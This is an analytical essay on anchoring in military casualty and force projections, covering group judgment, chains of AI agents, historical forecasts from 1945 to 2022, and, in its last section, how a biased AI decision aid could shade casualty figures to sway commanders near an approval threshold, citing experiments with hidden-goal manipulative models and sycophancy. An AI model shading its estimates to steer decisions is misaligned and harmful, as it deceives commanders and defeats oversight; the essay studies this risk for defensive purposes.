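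Other experiments also found only modest benefits from deciding in groups. In *The effects of group decisions and group-shifts*, people decided alone, then in a group, then alone again. Groups anchored much as individuals did, but discussion moved people's choices further from the anchor. *Anchor Selection and Group Dynamics in Newsvendor Decisions* used a task in which people decide how much stock to order before they know the demand, much as a supply officer orders ammunition. Groups of three were as prone to anchoring as individuals but made smaller or fewer errors. Participants could anchor on any of several numbers and tended to choose one nearer the best answer, so anchoring did not always cause large errors.

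Staff groups also often have several numbers in front of them. *The Effect of Multiple Anchors on Anchoring in Individual and Group Judgment* (Whyte and Sebenius, 1997) was an early study of this situation. One idea in this research is that members' own estimates act as additional anchors that compete with the outside number. That would help only if the members' estimates differed from the outside number to begin with.

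The order in which people hear estimates matters too. In *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors*, individuals who saw both a high and a low anchor gave answers in between, but the first anchor had more influence. *Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) uses a mathematical model to show that the consensus a group reaches can depend on who speaks when, even if its members are fairly rational. If a staff meeting opens with the machine's projection and then the chief of staff's opinion of it, the last officer to speak has little chance to shift the result.

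Rank could make anchoring worse. In one small experiment, four-person groups of students who all trusted the same member, but not one another, anchored more than people working alone. The difference was clear only for low anchors, and there were only ten such groups. Still, a planning team that defers to one senior officer may protect against anchoring little better than that officer would alone.

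### Ten research-council panels

Sociologist Lambros Roumbanis saw something similar outside the laboratory while observing ten panels at the Swedish Research Council decide which research proposals deserved funding (Roumbanis, 2015, *Akademiska omdömen under osäkerhet*, "Academic judgments under uncertainty"). The reviewers graded each proposal, and the panel had a ranking based on the average grades when it met. Members then negotiated until they reached a consensus.

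Roumbanis argues that the average ranking acted as a collective anchor, and that its influence came from the combination of numerical grades and pressure to agree. On this view, some of what earlier observers of peer review had attributed to chance was anchoring. But there were no comparison panels without a ranking, so the observations cannot show how much the ranking changed the decisions. Panels also had good reason to stay fairly close to the ranking, since it summarized the judgments of people who had read the proposals.

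Staff who use a decision matrix convert their judgments into scores, combine them, and then discuss the result as if it were new evidence. An officer who scored a plan's casualties as "4 out of 5" because of the machine's projection can easily be reassured when the plan ranks first, even though the ranking partly reflects that same projection.

### AI agents that pass figures to one another

AI agents can now do parts of this staff work, with one summarizing reports, a second assessing them and a third recommending a decision. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) describes a pipeline of this kind in which the deciding agent never sees the original text. If the first agent in such a pipeline shortened "10,000, assuming a fortified zone" to "10,000", the deciding agent could not detect the omission.

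Experiments suggest that this worry is realistic. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a short news article through chains of 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent was told to share the important parts with the next. On average, 8.8 of the 26 tracked details survived, and most losses came in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted well, while quotations and hedges disappeared quickly. One of the hedges was a warning that the project's budget was likely to increase.

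In a related test, texts that began with different levels of certainty all drifted toward moderate confidence. A nearly certain estimate and a wild guess could therefore sound alike by the end. Readers found texts from the ends of chains more credible and polished than the originals but recalled the facts less well. No real staff would use 100 agents in a row. An instruction to preserve every range and source might also work better than one to share the important parts. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly tested repeated translation, also found that longer and more complex chains usually caused more distortion.

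The closest evidence on how one agent's number affects the next agent's comes from *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026). Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, sometimes after reading that an earlier attempt had received a failing score, which the researchers picked at random. Seeing that score lowered the average grade given by seven of the eight models. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and the share of texts they passed fell by 22 and 14 percentage points respectively. In a separate task with company data, models that saw an incorrect earlier label replaced about 10 percent of their correct answers with it.

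The models' response to the score was somewhat reasonable, because the prompt presented it as genuine. The prompt also described the text as a revision, which may account for part of the drop. Further analysis, mainly of GPT-4.1, suggested that the presence of a failing score mattered much more than how low it was. If agents treat casualty figures the same way, the simple chain above describes them poorly, since it assumes that a more distant number shifts judgments more.

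With that caution, a simple calculation shows why it matters which numbers an agent can see. Suppose three agents would each answer 4,000 unprompted, and each gives a weight of 0.4 to whatever figure it receives. If the first agent sees an original estimate of 10,000 and each later agent sees only the previous answer, their answers are 6,400, 4,960 and 4,384. If they instead share a file and respond to the average of every figure in it, their answers are 6,400, 5,680 and 5,344, because the original estimate stays in the file and directly affects each answer. A staff officer who averaged all four figures in the file would get 6,856, compared with 5,500 if the agents had answered without seeing any figures.

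With more agents, early answers can dominate. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), populations of 720 agents chose and recommended songs one after another, seeing how many recommendations each song already had. When the list put the most recommended songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did, in all 13 models tested.

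Most of the models herded more than people had in a similar experiment with music downloads, although the tasks differed too much for an exact comparison. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result. Choosing songs is very different from estimating casualties, but a commander who hears that hundreds of AI agents favour one plan should ask how many chose before seeing the others' choices.

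## Casualty and force projections in major war decisions

If anchoring shapes decisions about war, later projections in past wars should have stayed close to early ones even after the plan or the enemy changed. The 1991 Gulf War comes closest to this pattern, and computer models probably produced some of its early projections. But each war happens only once, so none of these cases yields an anchoring index.

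### The Gulf War: 20,000 in September and 20,000 in February

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. In early September, *U.S. News & World Report* reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council expected 20,000 to 30,000 Americans dead and wounded in a war to drive the Iraqis out. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts*, the press traced the figures to Pentagon computer models. The Pentagon had held a wargame on 25 August, but the institute calls its link to the estimate circumstantial. The first public estimate therefore probably came from a computer model, but no one has shown which one.

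The same range soon appeared in a much worse forecast. *Accuracy of Pre-Kuwait War Forecasts* (Dupuy, 1991) quotes a newspaper columnist whose Pentagon sources expected 20,000 to 30,000 killed in two weeks.

The Army's Personnel Command, which supplies replacement soldiers, began with a higher figure of about 40,000 losses. Hollandsworth (2015), in *Personnel Replacement Operations during Operations Desert Storm and Desert Shield*, cites an account of the figure's origin in which an officer took an existing replacement plan for the region out of his safe and "dusted it off", and the Army headquarters in the theatre made only minor changes to it. The Dupuy Institute thinks the figure probably came from plans for a different war, the defence of Saudi Arabia.

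This is the clearest sign of a number staying in use after its assumptions no longer held, but it may not show that anyone believed the number. The plan listed replacements by specialty and rank, which takes a long time to compile, so a staff in a hurry had good reason to reuse the plan.

The early official estimates very likely assumed a frontal attack by one Army corps and a Marine force. In October, Schwarzkopf's chief of staff presented a one-corps plan in Washington and said Schwarzkopf did not recommend it. The administration then approved a flanking attack with two corps, partly because it was worried about casualties.

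A larger force going around the main defences should lose fewer soldiers. Yet in December, according to the Dupuy Institute, medical staff told Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to expect 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 killed. In mid-February, after a month of bombing, a personnel forecast was still for 20,000 casualties, but in just the first five days of ground combat.

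The casualty estimate was 20,000 in both September and February, but the implied daily rate may have risen. If the September figure covered a 20-day campaign, it implied 1,000 casualties a day. The February figure covered five days, which implied 4,000 a day. Planners who had anchored on the earlier daily rate would have forecast about 5,000 casualties for five days. They may have anchored on the total instead, or the two figures may have been unrelated.

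It is also unclear whether the same people made the 40,000 and 20,000 forecasts. The Dupuy Institute attributes the February forecast to Personnel Command, while Anderson attributes it to Third Army, which commanded the Army's ground forces in the war. The figure appears to come from a Third Army headquarters memo of 18 February, which attributes it to the commander of "PERSCOM". This could mean the command in the United States or the 10th Personnel Command in Saudi Arabia, whose commander worked with Third Army's senior staff. If it meant the 10th, both attributions are roughly right, and the two forecasts came from different offices.

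### Other reasons for a high forecast

A staff that started again from scratch in February could also have arrived at 20,000. In the Army's 1987 loss-rate table, a division of 15,000 attacking a fortified zone loses 2,865 soldiers in five days. Third Army had seven American divisions:

7 × 2,865 = 20,055

The match may be a coincidence. The real divisions varied in size and did not all attack fortifications, and the available accounts don't record which method the forecaster used. The table's rates for an ordinary position would give 11,970. The table has no entry for a month of bombing or for an enemy who wants to surrender, so it would give the same answer before and after the air campaign. A forecast can therefore stay the same because the method leaves out what has changed, even if no one is reluctant to revise it.

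Planners also overestimated the number of Iraqi troops. The Pentagon maintained that Iraq had more than 500,000 in the theatre. A House committee later found that there may have been as few as 183,000 when the ground war began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds Iraq Troop Strength Overestimated* (1992). An Air Force survey estimated 200,000 to 220,000. Planners who did not know that the Iraqi force had shrunk cannot be faulted for adjusting too little for the change.

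They did know some of the favourable news. On 20 February, Third Army's intelligence staff reported a serious morale problem among the Iraqis. As the ground war began, it estimated that Iraq had lost 53 percent of its artillery and 42 percent of its armour in the sector. But since September, planners had assumed that bombing would cut Iraqi strength by about half before any ground attack. If the casualty forecast made the same assumption, those reports confirmed it and were no reason to lower the forecast.

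### Planning for too many casualties

After the war, Schwarzkopf gave another explanation, telling a Senate committee that the figure of 20,000 casualties was a "worst-case estimate", the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Was Ready for 20,000 Casualties*. His forces had 18,000 hospital beds in 65 facilities, with 41,000 medical staff.

Medical planners should aim above their best guess, because a shortage of beds is worse than a surplus. They should keep adding beds until

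chance of needing the next bed = cost of a spare bed / (cost of a spare bed + cost of a missing bed)

If a missing bed does 19 times as much harm as a spare one, planners should stop adding beds when the chance of needing another falls to 1/(1 + 19), or 5 percent. A staff that thought casualties were as likely to fall below 5,000 as above it, with a 5 percent chance of exceeding 20,000, would therefore be right to prepare for 20,000 but wrong to tell the president to expect that many.

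Schwarzkopf seems to have kept his own casualty estimate separate from his staff's estimate of 20,000. Anderson cites a report that Schwarzkopf expected 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. This suggests that he didn't simply adopt the staff's number, but it doesn't rule out anchoring, because he might have said 2,000 if he hadn't seen their estimate.

The medical explanation fits the December briefing best, because medical staff gave that briefing, but it doesn't explain the 7,000 projected deaths, since the dead would need no beds. Deaths made up 35 percent of the projected casualties, compared with 20 percent in Dupuy's preferred scenario. The February figure came from personnel officers, who had a similar reason to aim high, since running out of replacements is worse for a unit than having too many.

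A worst case should also improve when the situation does, unless it depends on a danger that remains. Chemical weapons were such a danger. Planners had assumed from the start that Iraq would use them, and Schwarzkopf called a chemical attack "the nightmare scenario". Bombing could reduce that risk, but nobody could be sure the risk was gone.

Cautious planning and a method that couldn't account for the bombing probably explain most of the record. Anchoring may have contributed, since the figure of 20,000 to 30,000 was famous by then. To show that it did, a historian would need working papers in which a staff started from that figure and adjusted it.

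### How the outside forecasts compared

The Department of Defense counted 147 American battle deaths and 467 wounded, a total of 614. The table compares the main forecasts with that result.

| Forecast | Killed | Killed and wounded | Multiple of 614 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs and National Security Council, as reported in September 1990 | Not given | 20,000–30,000 | 33–49 |
| Barry Posen, November | 1,000 in the lower case | 4,000–10,000 | 7–16 |
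| Joshua Epstein, December | 1,049–4,136 | 3,000–16,000 | 5–26 |
| Medical staff, December | 7,000 | 20,000 | 33 |
| Dupuy's preferred scenario, before the war | 1,154 | 5,759 | 9 |
| John Mearsheimer, January 1991 | Under 1,000 | Not given | – |
| Personnel command, February | Not given | 20,000 in five days | 33 |

Mearsheimer, a political scientist, came closest. He predicted that the coalition would beat the Iraqis in a week or less, and the ground war lasted about four days. He compared the quality of the two armies rather than using a combat model. However, his casualty figure of "under 1,000" was an upper limit, which is easier to get right than a point estimate.

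Posen, also a political scientist, scaled his forecast from Allied losses in Normandy and Israeli losses in 1967 and 1973. Epstein, a military analyst, used a computer model, which he later defended in the Los Angeles Times' *Doomsday for War Forecasts*, pointing out that the Iraqis had not resisted and that a model of war doesn't apply "if the war doesn't happen". His explanation is fair, but a commander needs the forecast before knowing whether the enemy will fight.

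Sources disagree about what Dupuy forecast. His own March 1991 review gives the 5,759 in the table. Anderson gives 3,337, and says that Dupuy told Congress in December that casualties would not exceed 2,000. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* reproduces all his projections for five plans, which range from 380 casualties for ten days of bombing to 11,290 for a 20-day frontal assault, with a margin of error of 50 percent either way. The range for a siege followed by a ground attack was 2,422 to 6,809, which includes both 3,337 and 5,759. The claim about 2,000 is harder to reconcile, because the projections for every plan with a ground attack start above 2,000 before the margin of error is applied.

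Dupuy's review said nobody else had come as close, but it overlooked Mearsheimer. Even reduced by 50 percent, 5,759 would be more than four times the actual total. Dupuy later recalculated the ground war with better assumptions and got 496 casualties, but by then he knew the actual outcome, and he did not publish the details.

The outside forecasters may also have anchored on the official figures. The Dupuy Institute says the figure of 20,000 to 30,000 became an unofficial benchmark that prompted analysts to publish their own estimates. Most of those estimates were well below the benchmark but still too high, which is consistent with starting from it and adjusting down too little. But the forecasters also shared the official belief in a large and determined Iraqi army, which would produce the same pattern. Dupuy, for example, assumed 480,000 Iraqi troops.

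Dupuy also described a reaction that looks like anchoring. Before the war, some analysts told him that his loss rates seemed low, and he noted that they had seen the higher rates in Pentagon models. They could equally well have thought the Pentagon's models were better than his. Davis and Blumenthal, however, had told senior defence officials in early 1990 that the department's approach to combat modelling was "fatally flawed".

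Government Executive's *Pentagon war game simulations grow more complex* (2001) reports that the models accurately predicted the course of the air campaign, which depended on physics such as whether radar could detect a stealth aircraft. Stars and Stripes (1990) reported that models of ground warfare supported the administration's promise of an overwhelming victory. The models did not accurately predict how many Iraqis would stand and fight.

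The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* notes that after the bombing began, but before the ground attack, Dupuy said publicly that his estimates were probably too high. He had built the model and knew which of its assumptions no longer held. An officer who received only the total would have found it much harder to judge whether it was too high.

### What the high numbers changed

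The administration decided to send a second corps and go around the Iraqi defences partly because of the early estimates. If that decision reduced casualties, the forecast proved wrong partly because the administration acted on it. The 614 American casualties therefore don't show how many a one-corps frontal attack would have caused.

*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) argues that losses were so low because advanced coalition weapons met Iraqi troops who made serious mistakes. Using computer reconstructions of one battle, Biddle concluded that without those mistakes, coalition casualties would probably have reached or exceeded pre-war expectations. If so, the pessimists judged reasonably what a competent enemy could do but overestimated Iraqi competence. This evidence is weaker than the casualty count because the reconstruction is itself a combat model.

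High projections also made some commanders more cautious. Thomas Rhame, who commanded the 1st Infantry Division, later wrote that the corps had expected the division to lose 25 to 40 percent of its strength opening a path through the Iraqi defences, and was sometimes reluctant to count on it afterwards. The division still went on to fight the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. Government Executive reports that some units advanced too cautiously because of the models and because every enemy in their training simulations fought to the death.

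John Mueller's *The Perfect Enemy* (1995) argues that overestimates of the Iraqis led to much bombing that was almost certainly unnecessary. According to Anderson, the Army and Navy also cancelled at least $323 million in contracts after the war, though not all of that spending resulted from casualty forecasts. Too low a forecast could have done far more harm, because wounded soldiers would have arrived at hospitals without enough beds.

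### The invasion of Japan, 1945

American planners preparing to invade Japan in 1945 made their projections without computers, so the case can show how leaders treat an early number but not whether they treat a machine's number differently.

At the end of May, former president Herbert Hoover sent President Harry Truman a memorandum suggesting that peace with Japan could save 500,000 to one million American lives. He did not show how he had calculated this. Military planners had produced a similar figure in August 1944 from the battle of Saipan, where about one American had died for every seven Japanese soldiers. Japan had some 3.5 million soldiers:

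3,500,000 / 7 = 500,000

The calculation assumes that American troops would have to kill the entire Japanese army at the Saipan rate. It is uncertain whether Hoover knew of the calculation.

Truman passed the memorandum to his advisers, and Army planners thought its figures much too high. He also asked the Joint Chiefs to estimate the losses. Their war planners suggested about 193,500 casualties, including 40,000 dead, for landings on the southern island of Kyushu and then near Tokyo. On 18 June, General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, read Truman a paper that omitted this figure. According to the paper, it was "considered wrong to give any estimate in numbers" because earlier Pacific battles had differed so much.

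The paper gave casualty ratios from those battles instead. Marshall expected about 350,000 Japanese troops on Kyushu. By early August, intercepted messages had raised the estimate to about 560,000. The table applies the ratios to both figures, assuming the Americans would have to kill or capture the whole garrison.

| Earlier battle | American to Japanese losses | Implied American casualties, 350,000 defenders | Implied American casualties, 560,000 defenders |
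|---|---|---|---|
| Luzon | 1 to 5 | 70,000 | 112,000 |
| Leyte | 1 to 4.6 | 76,000 | 122,000 |
| Okinawa | 1 to 2 | 175,000 | 280,000 |
| Iwo Jima | 1 to 1.25 | 280,000 | 448,000 |

Withholding a total still left Truman with anchors. An estimate based on Luzon would be a quarter as large as one based on Iwo Jima. Marshall chose Luzon, and said casualties in the first 30 days on Kyushu should not exceed that campaign's total of about 31,000. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, chose Okinawa, where he said the troops had suffered 35 percent casualties. He then asked how many troops would land on Kyushu, and Marshall answered 766,700. Thirty-five percent of that is about 268,000, but the minutes do not record anyone calculating it.

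General Douglas MacArthur, who would have commanded the landings, had sent an estimate of about 105,000 battle casualties over 90 days. Before the meeting, Marshall asked him whether the figure for the first 30 days was his best estimate or a basis for planning hospitals. MacArthur replied that it was a routine planning figure and that he did not expect such heavy losses. The exchange resembles Schwarzkopf's testimony in 1991, except that Marshall asked before the decision. MacArthur also wanted the invasion to go ahead, which gave him a reason to play down the number.

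Truman approved the Kyushu landings. As the Japanese garrison grew that summer, some planners began to consider alternatives, but there is no known record of Truman receiving a new casualty estimate before Japan surrendered in August. It looks as if the first estimate remained in place even though the facts had changed, but the war may also have ended before the Joint Chiefs brought the question back to him.

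Historians disagree about how seriously anyone took the largest figures. Truman later said the atomic bombs had saved half a million American lives. Barton Bernstein argued in 1986 that this figure was a post-war myth, because military planners had expected far fewer deaths. D. M. Giangreco replied that Truman had read Hoover's memorandum and acted on it, and that the Army was preparing for very heavy losses. The dispute is partly between estimates of different things. The planners' estimate of 40,000 dead covered two landings, while the half-million figure was for a war against Japan's whole army.

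Bernstein is more convincing on what the Joint Chiefs told Truman in June, and Giangreco on whether the larger number was circulating before the bombs fell. Truman's later figure of half a million matches Hoover's lower figure, so Truman may have been remembering Hoover's estimate. He also had a political reason to prefer a large number once he had to defend using the bomb.

### Iraq in 2003

Biddle wrote in 1996 that planners were using the 1991 Gulf War as the standard for sizing American forces and judging acceptable casualties. In Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam*, published in January 2003, Michael O'Hanlon observed that analysts had become warier of forecasting losses. He thought the Gulf War forecasts had still been useful, because nearly all the independent ones had correctly predicted a short war with far fewer casualties than Korea or Vietnam.

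The main dispute before the 2003 invasion of Iraq was over troop numbers. The existing war plan called for roughly 400,000 or more. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld pressed for far fewer, and the United States invaded with about 150,000. In February 2003, General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told the Senate that occupying Iraq would take "several hundred thousand soldiers". Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, called that estimate "wildly off the mark".

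Rumsfeld knew the old figure but thought it was out of date and moved far from it, which is the opposite of anchoring. The smaller force defeated the Iraqi army quickly but was too small to keep order afterwards.

Planning slides from August 2002 projected that about 5,000 American troops would remain in Iraq by December 2006. The actual number that month was around 140,000. The slides assumed that a working Iraqi government would take over, and officials who believed this could have badly misjudged the timeline without anchoring on any number.

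### Ukraine in 2022

In early February 2022, news outlets reported that General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion, with 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers killed. The public accounts do not indicate whether a model produced these numbers.

Kyiv held in 2022, and Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the Senate that March that he had been wrong to doubt the Ukrainians' will to fight. In 1991, American forecasters had overestimated the Iraqis' will to fight. Will to fight was crucial in both wars, but nobody could measure it beforehand, so any estimate based on troop and weapon counts was unreliable.

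A 72-hour forecast is also easy to abandon, because everyone knows within three days whether it was right. Russia's leaders had more at stake in their own forecast. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, concluded from captured documents and other evidence that Russia had planned to complete the invasion in ten days. Many of its units were unprepared when the fighting lasted longer. That might reflect anchoring on the ten-day figure, but the planners had also kept their intentions secret from most of the force, which left it little time to prepare for anything else.

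### Iran in 2026

The public record does not show whether commanders received a machine-generated casualty total, troop requirement or end date before the war with Iran began. Stanley's office was preparing for fights of 90 to 180 days, but those were planning cases for supplies, not forecasts of this war. Without a documented first number, no one can tell whether later estimates stayed near it.

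## What a biased decision aid could gain by shading its numbers

A decision aid's numbers could favour one decision, as General MacArthur's may have in 1945. Shading here means reporting a number that differs from the best available estimate in a direction that favours a particular choice. If a casualty model's best estimate is 3,500 and the reported figure is 2,000, the shading is 1,500.

Shading could have at least four causes. Training may have given the aid a goal that differs from its operators'. For example, a model rewarded whenever a commander accepted its plan might learn to produce numbers that get plans accepted. An enemy might corrupt the aid's training data or feed it false sensor readings. A company that sells both planning software and drones would profit if the software made drone-heavy plans look cheap. And language models tend to agree with their users, so an aid built on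 one might report what the commander seems to hope for.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn about misaligned goals, tampering and the tendency to please, and suggest that a decision aid might understate collateral damage when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. They say researchers have observed such failures in experiments with advanced AI models, but they don't report a case of a military decision aid shading an estimate.

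### How far a shaded number moves a decision

If a commander gives the machine's number a weight of *w*, shading it by *s* moves the final estimate by

shift = *w* × *s*

Suppose a commander approves operations expected to cost fewer than 3,000 casualties, and privately expects 3,500 from the one under review. An honest report of 3,500 would leave that estimate unchanged, and the commander would refuse. If the report is 2,000 and gets a weight of 0.4, the final estimate is

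0.6 × 3,500 + 0.4 × 2,000 = 2,900

and the commander approves. The shading of 1,500 moved the estimate by only 600, but that was enough.

Suppose the commander's unaided estimates for many operations are spread evenly from 1,000 to 6,000. Honest reports would match these estimates, but the aid reports 1,500 less each time. The commander's final estimates then fall by 600, which changes the decision only for operations with unaided estimates between 3,000 and 3,600. These are 12 percent of all operations (600 / 5,000) and a fifth of those the commander would otherwise have refused.

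Shading influences decisions mostly near the threshold. If the commander expects 3,100 casualties, shading the report down by more than 250 is enough to secure approval. If the commander expects 4,500, the shading must exceed 3,750, which means a report below 750. If the commander expects 5,000 or more, even a report of zero casualties would not secure approval. But if most operations are near the threshold, with unaided estimates spread evenly from 2,500 to 4,000, the same shading of 1,500 changes 40 percent of decisions. An audit should therefore check the aid's errors near the threshold separately, because an average over all reports could hide them.

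Some rules use the machine's number directly, which gives it a weight of 1. Under the casualty cutoffs that the Pentagon dropped in 2018, if a strike's cutoff was 15, shading the estimate from 16 to 14 would have kept the decision with the original commander, regardless of that commander's own estimate.

### Small shifts over a campaign

In a campaign of 25 proposed operations, changing 12 percent of decisions means the commander approves about three operations they would otherwise have refused. The unaided estimates for those three average 3,300 casualties, so if the estimates are accurate, the operations would cause about 9,900 casualties.

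The commander's own estimates may also drift toward the aid's bias. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether sets of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy on average. In each trial, participants answered, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. The system called about 65 percent of the sets "more sad", although the correct share was half. Participants' initial answers, given before they saw the system's, gradually took on the same bias, going from 51 percent "more sad" in the first block of trials with the system to 61 percent in the last.

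Something similar happened in the credit-rating study, where first estimates came to resemble the system's advice. Suppose that after months with the aid, the commander's own estimates are 750 too low. The aid's reports are still 1,500 too low and still have a weight of 0.4, so the final estimates are now too low by

0.6 × 750 + 0.4 × 1,500 = 1,050

and 21 percent of decisions change instead of 12. This is an extrapolation, because judging faces takes seconds and participants saw hundreds of sets, whereas a commander may see a few campaign projections a year.

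Warnings can reduce this kind of learning. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had participants diagnose a fictional disease from the colours in tissue samples, with help from an AI system that made systematic mistakes. People who read a warning about AI errors picked up less of the system's bias, but they still made more mistakes than people who worked alone.

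### When the commander knows about the bias

The calculations so far assume that the commander gives the report a fixed weight and never asks whether it is skewed. A commander who knew the bias could correct for it, and the shading would achieve nothing. Economists have studied how much a biased adviser can communicate to someone who knows about the bias.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model. An adviser knows something that the decision-maker does not, and their preferences differ in a way that both understand. The adviser can't credibly report an exact figure, and in equilibrium reveals only which of several intervals contains it. The closer their preferences are, the more informative the reports can be.

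For example, suppose an adviser knows exactly how many casualties an operation will cause, while the commander knows only that every figure from 1,000 to 6,000 is equally likely. The commander wants an accurate estimate, and the adviser wants one 500 below the truth. An exact report would fail, because the adviser would always understate it and the commander would know. A report of "low" or "high" can work if the boundary *a* is where the adviser doesn't mind which one the commander hears. The commander responds to each report with the midpoint of its interval, so the adviser's preferred estimate at the boundary must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

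*a* − 500 = ½ × [(1,000 + *a*)/2 + (*a* + 6,000)/2]

*a* = 4,500

A report of "low" therefore means anything from 1,000 to 4,500, and the commander estimates 2,750. A report of "high" means 4,500 to 6,000, and the commander estimates 5,250. These estimates are right on average, so the adviser gains nothing from its bias. The bias still harms the commander, whose typical error is 878, when an honest adviser could have reduced it to zero. If the adviser wanted estimates 1,500 below the truth, the commander could learn nothing from any report.

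Real audiences include people who take reports at face value. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) showed that this gives an adviser a reason to exaggerate, and that the credulous are deceived even though experienced listeners work out the truth. Suppose an adviser wants a group of officers' average estimate to be 500 too low, and a quarter of them believe whatever they hear. The adviser must report a figure 2,000 too low, because the credulous quarter will accept it and the rest will add the 2,000 back.

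This result requires that the adviser can always exaggerate further. Casualties can't fall below zero, so if the true figure were 1,500, the adviser could not report a number 2,000 lower. At the low end, different true figures would produce the same report, and even experienced officers could not tell them apart. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) found similar bunching of reports at the extreme when lying itself leaves the adviser worse off. The limit at zero would not constrain an aid that exaggerated casualties to discourage an operation.

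For a military aid, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that commanders know the direction and size of the bias. They might guess a vendor's interests, but a bias from tampering could be in either direction. A wrong guess can also introduce error. A commander who adds 1,500 to an honest report and gives the result a weight of 0.4 ends up with an estimate 600 too high.

### Experiments with steered conversations

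Several experiments gave language models a hidden goal and measured whether people moved toward it. They show what a decision aid could achieve if it had such a goal, whether from misalignment or tampering.

The largest study, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the task closest to a numerical estimate, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then talked to a model told to favour one of them. Both versions of the model, including one told not to deceive, moved people's choices more than one-sided written cards did. The results on health supplements were mixed, and the version told not to deceive was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

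In the public policy conversations, the version instructed to manipulate used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3 percent of its replies, compared with 8.8 percent for the other version, but the two were about equally effective. A command that screened an aid's output for manipulative language could therefore miss much of its influence, and a shaded casualty figure may contain no such language.

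Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people make hypothetical choices with help from an AI agent. In financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4 percent of cases when their agent had a hidden harmful goal and in 28.3 percent when it was neutral. These figures come from the results section; the abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 percent. Most people with the manipulative agent still found it helpful.

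A biased aid's influence may fade with repeated use. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for right or wrong quiz answers and was more persuasive than people with a financial incentive to persuade. Its arguments for wrong answers lowered quiz takers' accuracy, but it became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while the humans did not. In Glickman and Sharot's study, by contrast, participants grew more biased over time, perhaps because the AI system displayed its answers without arguing for them. If so, a plain number on a slide could have a more lasting effect than a persuasive assistant, but nobody has tested this with casualty projections.

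These conversational experiments show that current models can steer people, but in all of them researchers told the model which way to steer. It is still conjecture that a military aid would develop such a goal in training and shade its numbers to serve it.

### Sponsored books and flattering advice

The evidence on vendors' interests comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". Of those who used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one, compared with 61.2 percent of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. Only about a fifth of the chatbot's users reported noticing any bias.

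When the researchers warned people and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5 percent still chose one, a drop small enough that it could easily be due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to hide the promotion, the share fell to 40.7 percent, so having to be subtle reduced its influence. A commander has much more reason to resist a suggestion than a reader choosing among many acceptable books. Still, the experiment suggests that a line in a contract disclosing the vendor's interests would be weak protection.

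AI models can tend to please users without a hidden instruction to do so. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that AI models sided with the person describing a personal dispute in 51 percent of cases where human readers had not. This is good evidence that ordinary models flatter people, but it concerns approval of people's behaviour, not numerical estimates.

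Flattery would protect each commander's first opinion, whereas a fixed bias would favour one decision. Suppose a commander expects 2,500 casualties and gives the aid's report a weight of 0.4. An honest report of 4,500 would produce a final estimate of 3,300, and the commander would refuse the operation. A flattering report of 3,000 would produce a final estimate of 2,700, and the commander would approve it. A pessimistic commander would get a report shaded toward their own high estimate, and might refuse an operation that an honest report would have made acceptable.

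Flattering advice may still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision tasks, including investments and forecasts. Their chatbot offered 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than people who had no chatbot. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82 percent had predicted the reverse.

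A more flattering chatbot brought people together less, but it did not leave them further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think users discount the flattery they expect and respond only to flattery beyond that, much as experienced listeners do in the theory of biased advisers. This is reassuring about familiar chatbots, but an officer may not have a similar sense of how biased a new casualty model is.

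### Why larger shading gains less

People tend to discount numbers far from their own, as participants in the credit-rating study did. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, had students estimate the dates of historical events, then showed them advice at different distances from their answers. In one study, the more knowledgeable students gave a weight of 0.31 to advice about 18 years away and 0.23 to advice about 72 years away. They also gave less weight to advice that pointed away from the truth, though nobody had told them the right answer.

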